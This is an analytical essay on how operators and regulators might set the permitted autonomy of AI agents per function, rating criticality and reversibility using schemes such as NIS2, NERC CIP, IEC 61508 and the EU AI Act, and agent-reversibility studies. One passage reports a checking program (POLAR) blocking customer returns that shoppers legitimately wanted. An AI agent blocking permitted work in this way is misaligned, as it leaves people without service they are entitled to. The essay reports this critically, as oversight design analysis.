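# Deciding how much autonomy AI may have in a societal system, by how critical the system is and how far its failures can be undone

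## What has to be decided, and the two opposite answers

Power companies, banks, freight firms, public offices and media platforms now use AI software that can act as well as advise. For each system that uses this software, an operator or a regulator has to decide what the software may do alone and what requires a person. A grid operator might let it forecast tomorrow's demand without approval but forbid it to open a circuit breaker. A benefits office might let it draft letters but allow only staff to stop a payment.

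The decision concerns permission rather than ability. An operator can sensibly require approval for every step a very capable system takes, and let a simple one run unattended.

People give two opposite answers. The first, called "infrastructure-first" here, allows AI in infrastructure but keeps it out of civic and cultural life. The second, "culture-first", does the reverse. Stating either answer precisely requires defining a few terms.

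### The terms

An *AI agent* is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment. For example, if someone wants to eat out on Friday, a chatbot can list restaurants, whereas an agent can book the table. This definition follows *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

A *function* is one task inside a system, such as forecasting demand or releasing a payment. Each function gets its own rating.

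*Criticality* is how much harm results if a function fails or acts wrongly, how many people are harmed, and how soon. A flat battery is more serious in a smoke alarm than in a doorbell because people could die in a fire without warning.

*Reversibility* is how fully and how fast people can undo the consequences of an action, and how much effort and money that takes. A misplaced book can be reshelved in a minute, while a shredded letter cannot be recovered. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who authorised it. Requiring approval can stop a bad action beforehand, but once the letter is shredded, the office manager's approval does not make it recoverable.

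An *autonomy level* is how much an AI system decides and does without a person's approval. An email assistant that drafts a reply and waits for its owner to press "send" has less autonomy than one that sends the reply itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mainly argues that developers choose this level and need not raise it as agents become more capable. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if its designers make it consult the user before each action, and a less capable one can safely work alone on a simple, well-defined job.

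*Operational reach* is what an AI system is technically able to change, whoever approves the change. Safin and Balta use the word "agency" for roughly this, though they also count what the system can read. Their examples from public offices show that one agent can have more autonomy than another but less reach. The first agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It runs almost without supervision but cannot alter any official record. The second can update a database entry or send a formal notice, but only when an official triggers that step. Safin and Balta think designers should let an agent change less when people have fewer chances to catch its errors.

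A *tier* is the highest autonomy level that the operator or regulator permits for a function, together with the required safeguards. Similarly, a learner may drive only with an experienced driver in the next seat, however well the learner drives. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a similar notion, the "Allowed Autonomy Level", and ties it to how much accountability an organisation will accept for the agent's actions. The Knight essay proposes certificates in which an outside body would state the maximum autonomy level for a particular agent in a particular environment. A tier is set for the function instead, so it applies to any agent the operator installs there.

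### Infrastructure-first

The case for letting AI into infrastructure is partly that engineers can express the goals as numbers and check whether an agent meets them. A grid has to keep supply equal to demand, a payment system has to move the right sum to the right account, and a warehouse has to have the part when the customer orders it. Many wrong actions also show up on an instrument within seconds, or in the accounts at the end of the day, so operators can correct or remove an agent before an error becomes routine. Infrastructure already has protective relays, spending limits and spare stock because human operators and mechanical parts fail, and on this view an AI agent is one more fallible component for the system to allow for.

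The essay *Keep The Future Human* argues generally for human control and would leave key decisions to people, but one of its demands fits this line of thought. It proposes that autonomous AI should come with a guarantee that states the probability that something will happen and gives a reason to believe that figure. Safety-critical engineering already works this way. A defender of the infrastructure-first answer can argue that such numbers are easiest to get for infrastructure.

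Nobody can produce them for civic and cultural life, because people disagree about the goal. They argue over what makes a benefits decision fair, what children should read and what counts as a healthy public debate, and these arguments are a large part of politics and culture. An agent needs a target to work towards, and whoever sets it settles the argument for everybody else. The harm is also slow, and no instrument measures a population's gradual loss of the habit of making up its own mind. By the time somebody notices, the people who would have to repair the damage have themselves changed. Many earlier cultural and social technologies had "profound, transformative effects on societies, for good and ill", according to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which gives some historical support for taking this harm seriously.

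American public opinion is fairly close to this answer. When the Pew Research Center asked where AI should play at least a small role, 74% accepted it in weather forecasting, 70% in searching for financial crimes and 66% in developing medicines, while 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports from the same survey that 60% oppose a role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country. But accepting that AI should have some part in a task is much weaker than letting it act without approval, and no more than about a third of respondents wanted it to play a big role in any area. Most respondents also accepted AI in some government work, including searching for benefit fraud (about 70%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%).

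Prominent supporters tend to back one half of the answer, either restriction or permission. Pope Leo argues for restriction in his encyclical of May 2026, warning that handing decisions to machines may "weaken personal creativity and judgment", in a passage quoted in Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). The permissive half has backers in the US Department of Energy, if Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is right about a set of the department's slides. According to the institute's summary of 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, she told the news site that the slides set out a strategy of using generative AI for nuclear purposes, including "the elimination of human intervention". That is a critic's description, and the department might put it differently.

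### Culture-first

The opposite answer judges AI by its worst possible error rather than its average record, because a wrong command in a power station, dam or water plant can kill people within minutes. Infrastructure also produces situations no one has seen before, where a system trained on past data is weakest. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI with a physical body, argues that cascading failures and unexpected disruptions are inherent in critical infrastructure, so fully autonomous AI remains inadequate under what it calls "systemic surprise". The paper recommends "bounded autonomy" rather than exclusion, with machines acting within limits and human judgement governing the rest.

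A single error in culture is small by comparison. A bad poem or a clumsy film recommendation wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, and the reader can ignore it, mock it or publish something better. Keeping AI out of culture would also restrict what everybody may write, make and read, which free societies have good reasons to be reluctant to do, whereas keeping it out of power stations restricts a few companies that already work under licence. Some people also see gains in civic use. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) lists among AI's benefits that it helps policymakers take in the views of many constituents, through AI-assisted deliberation and engagement with legislatures.

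Khlaaf probably states the restrictive answer most plainly. The headline of an interview by Weihe, *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, sums up Khlaaf's position. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the US government to ban generative AI even from the paperwork for nuclear permits, arguing that minute errors can compromise safety thresholds and end in catastrophe.

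Government security agencies are more selective. Nine of them, from seven countries, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (Australian Signals Directorate, December 2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there, but they accept many other uses in the same plants. More generally, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners advised organisations in May 2026 to keep AI agents to low-risk tasks.

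Lawmakers in California have tried to let AI into infrastructure on condition that a person approves what it does. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 833 covered state agencies in charge of transport, energy, communications, emergency services and financial services. It would have required them to monitor AI systems in real time and have a person review and approve any plan or action the AI proposed, according to McNerney's office. The state Senate passed it 36–0, but it stalled in the Assembly, as DiFeliciantonio reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (2026). McNerney came back with SB 1011, a narrower bill on electricity and gas utilities. It would have required utilities to show that they employ enough reviewers, so that understaffing does not turn human approval into a formality, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The bill went to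 the inactive file at McNerney's request on 28 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) comes closer than any other law to the whole culture-first answer. The act treats the private use of computers as part of the rights to property and free expression, and lets the state restrict lawful use only where it can demonstrate a compelling need. It also requires anyone who deploys a "critical" AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility to develop a risk management policy. The definition of "critical" mostly excludes chatbots and content-generating tools whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

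So Montana's law has the right structure, but the half that restricts AI is weak. The deployer writes the policy after turning the system on. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* recounts that legislators also removed an earlier version's requirement that operators be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time.

None of these people and bodies holds either answer in its pure form. At least one recent scheme for grading AI systems, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), doesn't make this division. It lists both the control of critical infrastructure and mass communication as domains that call for a stricter tier.

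### Why the unit is the function

Both answers give one verdict to a whole domain, and every domain contains trivial tasks as well as grave ones.

The agencies' guidance on operational technology gives a hypothetical example from the electricity sector, in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The risk it lists is that the company replaces equipment too early and wastes money. The guidance also mentions small AI models that run inside machinery controllers and help keep a process in a known safe state. A mistake by one of these models could injure someone.

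In payments, an agent can label card purchases as "groceries" or "travel" on a monthly statement, or release the transfers that settle debts between banks. In a supply chain, it can reorder packing tape or divide a scarce drug among hospitals. In Safin and Balta's civic example, an agent can create a pending case note, which a caseworker reads and amends before anything happens, or submit the completed filing, which only a formal cancellation or an appeal can reverse. In culture, an agent can pick the next song on a playlist, or decide which posts about an election reach millions of people the night before the vote.

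A single rule for "the grid" or for "culture" would have to forbid the packing-tape kind of task or permit the scarce-drug kind. Rating each function separately avoids that choice, at the price of more work. For one function, the work has five steps:

1. Rate its criticality.
2. Rate the reversibility of what happens when it goes wrong.
3. Grade the autonomy level the AI would have, and record its operational reach.
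4. Trace its dependencies, meaning the links by which one function needs another in order to work, because a minor function may feed a grave one.
5. Combine the results into a tier.

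## Rating how critical a function is

People rated criticality long before AI became a concern. Governments did it to choose which sites to guard and which companies to inspect, and engineers did it to identify the valves that must never stick. An operator who wants to rate a function can borrow from these schemes, but few of them rate single tasks. Most rate whole organisations, pieces of equipment or services to customers, and the newest scheme rates uses of AI.

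### Lists of sectors and organisations

The bluntest schemes are lists. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, imposes cybersecurity duties on organisations in 18 sectors. Its *Annex I Sectors of High Criticality* (2022) lists types of organisation, such as electricity suppliers, distribution operators and transmission operators. An organisation of a listed type usually comes under the directive if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million, so nobody has to estimate what harm its failure would do. It must then manage the risks to its computer systems and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

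The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), a companion law usually called the Critical Entities Resilience directive (CER), covers threats other than cyberattack, such as floods and sabotage. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify critical organisations one by one. Officials consider how many people rely on the service, how far a disruption would spread, how long it would last, and whether anyone else could provide the service. A designated organisation must assess its risks, take measures against them and report disruptions.

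The United States listed activities instead. In 2019 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published 55 National Critical Functions, among them "Transmit Electricity", "Maintain Supply Chains" and "Conduct Elections". An activity qualifies if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The list doesn't grade the functions or create legal duties; CISA uses it to analyse risk. A function here is much broader than a single task. Transmitting electricity, for example, involves thousands of tasks, from opening breakers to paying invoices.

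Britain grades infrastructure by how much its loss would affect essential services, the economy and life, according to *Criticality Scale*, an entry in the online glossary CIPedia. The version the Cabinet Office published in March 2010 runs from 0 to 5. Losing a category 1 site would affect thousands of people, category 2 tens of thousands, category 3 hundreds of thousands and category 4 millions. Losing a category 5 site would be a catastrophe with long-term national effects.

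The ministry in charge of each sector does the rating. According to the *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, ministries first map the essential functions, then find the systems that provide them and assess what would happen if a system failed. The Cabinet Office's *Keeping the Country Running* (2011), a guide to natural hazards, leaves it mainly to the systems' owners to act on the result and advises them to invest in proportion to the risk.

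Germany replaces most of this judgement with a calculation. Its regulation on critical infrastructure, the BSI-KritisV, sets a threshold of 500,000 people supplied and converts it into physical quantities. At 44 cubic metres of drinking water per person per year, the threshold for a waterworks is 22 million cubic metres a year. For a power station it is 104 megawatts of capacity, which the government lowered from 420 in 2021. Operators calculate for themselves whether they reach the threshold, and those that do must register and prove that their systems are secure. The rule is easy to check, but it treats a waterworks serving 499,000 people differently from one serving 500,000, though the two are almost equally important to the people they serve.

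### Ratings of components

Other schemes rate the systems within an organisation. FIPS 199, a 2004 standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers federal agencies' information and computer systems. The agency gives each one three ratings, for the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity (wrongful alteration of the data) and availability. A rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three determines which set of security controls the agency must install.

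The standard includes a worked example of a control system that distributes power to a large military base. Its live sensor readings rate high for integrity and availability, and its routine administrative records rate low for everything. Because both are in one system, the whole system rates high. An operator who rated each function separately would give the two different ratings.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the electricity grid. Under these standards, owners rate the computer systems that run the grid as low, medium or high impact. Systems are high impact if they are at control centres that balance at least 3,000 megawatts of generation, or at the control centres of coordinators who oversee whole regions. Systems at a power station are medium impact if they could disrupt at least 1,500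 megawatts there, and those at most smaller stations are low impact. High and medium impact systems are subject to detailed rules on access, monitoring and recovery, while low impact systems need only basic protection. Auditors check the owners' work.

NERC's scheme also covers a device only if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes of when it should have worked. This test usefully brings speed into the rating, but it tends to leave out slow influences, such as a planning model that is slightly wrong for months.

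The international standard IEC 61508 comes closest to rating a single task. It covers safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. Suppose engineers expect the pressure to become dangerous once in 10 years, and the company will accept a burst once in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed. The standard sorts these failure chances into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. SIL 1 covers chances between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter. The boiler valve falls into SIL 3, which covers chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

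For safety functions that work continuously or very often, the bands are defined by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 covers rates from one failure in 100,000 hours to one in a million, and SIL 4 from one in 100 million to one in a billion. The level determines how strictly engineers must design, build and test the function.

The infrastructure-first answer relies on figures like these when it cites safety engineering, but they are hard to obtain for AI. If failures occur at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that *r* is below one in 100 million, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%, which takes about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years for a single machine. Engineers normally avoid such long tests by relying on simple designs, duplicate parts and strict rules for writing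 software. These methods help much less with a neural network, because nobody can work out its behaviour from its design. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

### Services and how long people can do without them

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority require banks to rate their services by how long an outage customers and markets could tolerate. A bank first identifies its "important business services", such as customer transfers. A service is important if disrupting it could threaten the financial system or the bank, or cause customers intolerable harm. For each important service, the bank sets an *impact tolerance*, the longest disruption it considers tolerable, and its board approves it. Since 31 March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

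Using the service as the unit suits the customer's point of view, because a customer whose rent payment fails does not care which of the bank's computers broke down. But one service contains many functions, and some could stop for a week without anybody outside the bank noticing.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, also lets financial firms decide which of their functions are critical. A function is "critical or important" if disrupting it would materially impair the firm's finances or services, or if performing it defectively would breach the firm's legal obligations. The firm sets recovery targets for its functions, tests the systems behind the critical ones and puts stricter terms into contracts with the suppliers that support them. It must report major incidents, and more than two hours of downtime in a service supporting a critical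 or important function counts towards classing an incident as major.

### The EU's list of high-risk AI uses

These authorities were not thinking mainly about AI, but the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rates AI systems by what their makers intend them for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices. The second, which matters most here, is the list in the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024).

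The list includes safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also includes AI that helps judges interpret the law, AI intended to influence how people vote, and AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. So an assistant for assessing benefit claims will usually be high-risk, while most software in a power station will not.

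Whether infrastructure AI is high-risk depends on whether it counts as a "safety component", a term lawmakers narrowed this year. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, excludes AI used solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience, with no bearing on safety, but still covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, adds that the organisation using the AI must also be a designated critical entity under CER. On that reading, if two water companies installed identical software and only one was designated, only that company's system could be high-risk.

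The Commission's examples show how hard this line is to draw. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because drivers and control centres need to understand each other. A tool that forecasts grid imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals, is not high-risk, on the grounds that the link between the forecast and the harm is indirect, although the page says errors in it "can affect grid stability". Software that spots anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, but not if it only gives a human operator something to check. In a control room, however, giving an operator something to check can easily amount to supporting such a decision.

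The examples also come from the draft guidelines, and the amended law may not support all of them. If a bad imbalance forecast could endanger people, the law's new wording seems to make the forecasting tool a safety component, no matter how indirect the link is. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, expects the final version by the end of the year.

The company that develops the AI classifies it. The company can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision, but it must document that assessment and register the system. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to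 people with the training and authority to do it. The article does not require anyone to approve an action beforehand, except in remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match. A high-risk system can therefore have a high autonomy level, provided somebody is able to step in.

These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules are looser for systems already in use by then. For example, a private grid company that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 can keep it indefinitely without complying, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

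### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it rates | Threshold or grades | Who assigns the rating | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Organisations in 18 sectors | Mostly size: 50 staff, or over €10 million in turnover and balance sheet | The law, by sector and size | Cyber risk management; 24-hour warnings |
| CER | Organisations in 11 sectors | Significant disruption to an essential service | National governments | Risk assessment and resilience measures |
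| US National Critical Functions | Broad national activities | 55 activities, no grades | CISA | Risk analysis, no legal duty |
| UK criticality scale | Infrastructure sites and systems | 0 to 5, by impact of loss | Ministries | Priority for protection |
| Germany's BSI-KritisV | Installations | 500,000 people supplied | Operators, by formula | Registration and proof of security |
| FIPS 199 | Information and computer systems | Low, moderate or high, for three kinds of loss | US federal agencies | A matching set of security controls |
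| NERC CIP | Computer systems that run the grid | Low, medium or high, largely by megawatts and voltage | Owners, subject to audit | Cyber rules that tighten with the rating |
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions | SIL 1 to 4, by failure rate | Engineers, from a hazard analysis | Stricter design and testing |
| UK impact tolerances | Financial services to customers | Longest tolerable disruption | The firm's board | Scenario tests and investment |
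| DORA | Functions of financial firms | Material harm to the firm or its compliance | The firm | Recovery targets, tests, contract terms |
| EU AI Act | Intended uses of AI | On the list or off it | The AI's developer | Human oversight and other duties, from December 2027 |

In most rows from Germany's down, whoever assigns the rating also has to pay for its consequences, which gives them a reason to rate low. This is often unavoidable, because outsiders rarely know a plant or a bank well enough to rate it. Germany limits the temptation by fixing the formula, and NERC by fixing the megawatt thresholds and sending auditors. A test of "material" harm to a firm leaves much more room for argument.

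### One power station under three schemes

A 600-megawatt gas-fired power station would be critical infrastructure in Germany, because its capacity is nearly six times the threshold. In Ohio, its control systems would rate low under NERC's standards, because the station is well below 1,500 megawatts. They would rate higher only in special cases, for example if grid planners had named the station as necessary for keeping the grid stable.

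The two schemes rate the station differently because they measure different losses. Germany counts the people whose electricity the station could supply. NERC considers whether the wider grid would keep running without it, and a large grid has reserves to cover the sudden loss of a station this size.

Neither rating depends much on the danger to people who work at the station. Suppose the owner adds two AI tools. One monitors the burner and shuts off the gas when the flame goes out, before unburnt gas can explode. The other adjusts the mix of fuel and air to save money. If the station is in Germany and its owner is a designated critical entity, the AI Act would classify the flame detector as high-risk, but probably not the fuel saver unless a fault in it could also endanger someone. This classification is the most useful of the three for deciding on autonomy because it separates the two tasks.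 The German label covers both tools equally, and NERC's low rating would cover the flame detector even though its failure could kill workers.

### Three weaknesses

A fair criticism of sector lists is that they include trivial functions. NIS2 covers all the computer systems an organisation uses for its operations, which at a power company can include the one that orders food for the canteen. This makes some sense for cybersecurity, since an intruder might get in through the canteen's software and reach other systems from there. But it doesn't help decide how much autonomy AI may have, because a person doesn't need to approve every food order.

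Lists also miss some critical components. *Mass Criticality* (2026), a commentary on WiredGov, argues that as digital systems become more concentrated, ordinary components "quietly turn into de facto critical infrastructure". A list that officials revise every few years will tend to lag behind these changes. A function can be critical because of what depends on it, so raters need to trace those dependencies separately.

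A more serious problem for AI is that many schemes measure lost service but not wrong action. If the pump that adds chlorine at a waterworks stops, an alarm sounds and the operator has some time to fix it or switch to a spare. But if the pump adds fifty times too much chlorine, people drink the water while the service appears uninterrupted. An AI agent controlling the pump could cause either failure, and a rating based on hours of outage covers only the first.

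This criticism applies best to Germany's threshold, the British scale and impact tolerances, and much of CER. British financial firms do have to include corrupted or manipulated data among the scenarios they test, although the tolerance itself is mainly a length of time. The criticism applies less to the component schemes, since FIPS 199 has a separate rating for integrity, NERC counts misuse, and IEC 61508 covers dangerous failures whether or not the plant keeps running. CISA's definition of a National Critical Function also mentions corruption and dysfunction, but it has no grades for comparing which of the two would be worse.

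Civic and cultural harm is covered least. The Civil Contingencies Act, which the Cabinet Office uses to decide whether local infrastructure is critical, lists eight kinds of damage to human welfare, from loss of life to disrupted health services. Homelessness is one of them, so a court that wrongly evicts one family has arguably caused a listed harm, but thousands of unfair rulings on other matters would not count. NIS2 covers public administration but excludes courts and parliaments. CISA's broader list includes "Educate and Train" and "Preserve Constitutional Rights", but again without grades or duties. Canada's impact levels for automated government decisions do count effects on people's rights.

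Of the schemes in the table, the AI Act extends furthest, but it too is mostly limited to institutions. It covers courts, elections, schools and benefits, where a decision affects an identifiable person or vote. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final act left them off the high-risk list. The European Union now treats the risk assessments under its separate law on digital services as the starting point for AI inside such platforms. A system that slowly changes what millions of people read can therefore go without a high-risk rating even if it is harmful.

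### Rating a single function

An operator can still put together a reasonable rating from these parts. It can start as Britain does, by naming the function and then looking for the equipment. Following FIPS 199, it can give separate ratings for the function stopping and the function acting wrongly, and use the higher one. The British or German figures can supply the number of people affected, and the operator should also record how soon the harm would arrive, as with NERC's 15-minute threshold. The rating should leave out how likely the failure is. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, also scores severity and probability separately.

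One function of the benefits office is stopping a claimant's payments. If this function is unavailable for a week, the harm is limited: the office pays some people money they are not entitled to. If it wrongly stops 20,000 payments on the last day of the month, thousands of households may be unable to pay their rent within days. The function rates low for the harm from an outage but high for the harm from acting wrongly, so its overall rating is high. None of the outage-based schemes would have rated it high. Drafting a letter to tell a claimant about an office's new opening hours rates low on both counts, even though the same office does it on the same computers.

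## Rating whether a failure can be undone

Suppose the benefits office discovers on the third of the month that it wrongly stopped 20,000 payments. Staff can switch them back on in an afternoon, and every record will look as it did before. But some claimants will already have missed their rent or borrowed at high interest, and restoring the payments won't undo that.

An operator has to rate whether the consequences of an action can be undone, as well as the action itself. Deleting a sent message takes one click, but people may already have read it.

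### Restoration and compensation

*Restoration* returns the affected system to its earlier state. *Compensation* makes up for a harm that cannot be undone, for example through a refund or damages. A bank can restore an account record by correcting a misspelt name, but an airline can only compensate a passenger who missed a wedding. Compensation may fall short. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can bring back the earlier state or if the available remedies are not enough.

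*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever took the action can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. Suppose an AI agent edits a company's price list. The company can restore the list exactly if the software saved the old one, the agent has permission to put it back, and no customer has seen the new prices. If a customer has already ordered at the wrong price, exact restoration is impossible, even with good backups.

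Restoring a saved copy can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. A more careful method removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. So the longer an error goes unnoticed, the more people build on it and the harder it is to remove cleanly.

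The same action can also be reversible in one setting and not in another, so an operator can't tell from its name whether it can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved plain text and then reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

### Five classes for AI agents' tools

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five "Reversibility Classes" and suggest a rule for each. The examples in the table are new.

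| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act alone | Reading a file |
| Restorable | Writing back the saved state, under the three conditions | Act, then notify | Editing a private file with a saved copy |
| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Booking a hotel room with a cancellation fee |
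| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Removing an employee's access |
| Irreversible | Recovery and compensation are both impossible | Never act alone | Sending medical records to strangers |

The "hard to recover" class includes every change to the physical state of equipment. This is cautious but crude, since an operator can close some circuit breakers again within seconds, while a burnt-out transformer may take months to replace.

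Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings with AI assistance for 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They rated 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. The irreversible tools make up 21% of all the tools and 57% of those that change anything. These figures don't measure how often agents use each tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines that question using records of real use.

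Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the draft. Of the rest, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one. This review was not independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

The disagreement was mostly about the middle classes. The review confirmed 28 of 34 "no effect" ratings and 30 of 34 "irreversible" ones, but only one of 31 "restorable" ones. It moved 15 of the other 30 to "compensable", 10 to "hard to recover" and five to "irreversible". The sample deliberately included all the restorable and compensable tools, which are rare. If each class counted in proportion to its share of the 536 tools, agreement would be about 74%.

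Raters disagree partly because the rule is unclear. If changing a calendar entry automatically emails the guests, one rater may count only the entry, which is easy to change back, and another may count the email. But the review mostly moved tools to less reversible classes, which suggests that people who draft such ratings are too optimistic about recovery. An operator should therefore test a "restorable" rating by making the error on purpose in a copy of the system and trying to fix it. Until then, a less reversible class is the safer assumption.

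Labels that come with the tools are not a good substitute for rating whether a failure can be undone. The protocol lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example, but they cannot use it to mark an action as compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes for 481 tools, the result differed from their draft classification for 118 of them.

### Two other schemes

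*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. The idea comes from database design, where engineers have long split large transactions into steps and paired each step with another that compensates for it.

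The schemes rate even a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible. Either can be right, depending on the content. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it revealed somebody's diagnosis. This is a good reason to rate a function, such as "send appointment reminders", rather than a tool called "send email".

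Zhai and colleagues also prove that no planning method can avoid the loss from a wrong action that has no exact inverse. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but the result matters in practice. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but it can't unsend an email. Engineers can make a function more reversible by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancel command or holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. The delay creates an *intervention window*, the time between a wrong action and the resulting harm, during which a person or a safety device can prevent that harm.

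The paper sums up a task by its *reversibility ratio*, the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. This ratio can mislead. An agent with nine harmless tools and one that releases payments has a ratio of 0.9, even if it releases payments all day and some of them become legally final.

Zhai and colleagues tested recovery on simulated tasks, such as planning an event, by changing the instructions halfway through. One method undid work only from the earliest step that conflicted with the new instructions and could not simply be reversed. Another undid everything and started again. The results were about equally good, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale, but the selective method discarded an average of 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the full restart. Recovery can therefore waste little finished work when the software has accurate information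 about what each step did and how to undo it. The researchers provided that information by labelling every tool correctly in advance, but the review of the 536 tools suggests that real labels would be much less reliable.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks whether each action could be undone before allowing it. An expert first records how each tool's effects could be undone, if at all, using five categories: an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, compensation at a loss, irreversible use of something, and an effect outside the system. When an agent proposes a change, the program checks the current records and tries to assemble a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for irreversible and outside effects, and the whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. The program blocks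 the action if that score is below 0.80, so an action whose undo steps score 0.99 and 0.81 would go ahead.

Kang and colleagues tested the program with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better at the airline, but most did worse at the shop, where the program blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted. In a separate airline test with one model, a version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full program, so there is no evidence that searching for inverses helped more than general caution would have. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

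Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to forbid an action. A customer who asks to return a coat, for example, wants a lasting change. The operator should rate the consequences of the agent processing the wrong return, and consider them together with how critical the system is.

### Whether everything is irreversible

Rating reversibility at all faces a philosophical objection. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If a claimant spends a week worrying about rent, a later payment from the office can't undo that week. Nobody can undo an event if its description includes its exact date and circumstances.

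Sunstein replies that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on how much money and effort it would take to reverse the change. To call for special precautions, the change must also be harmful and large enough to care about. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't call for them. This reply seems right, and it suggests ranking failures by how much people can restore, how fast, and with how much money and effort.

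The speed of recovery needs particular care, because people often say "irreversible" without giving a period. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles that rely on the idea and found that about three-quarters never define it. Some use the word for changes that nothing could ever reverse, such as extinction, while others mean only that recovery would take longer than people can wait. An operator can avoid this confusion by writing "restorable within two days" instead of "reversible".

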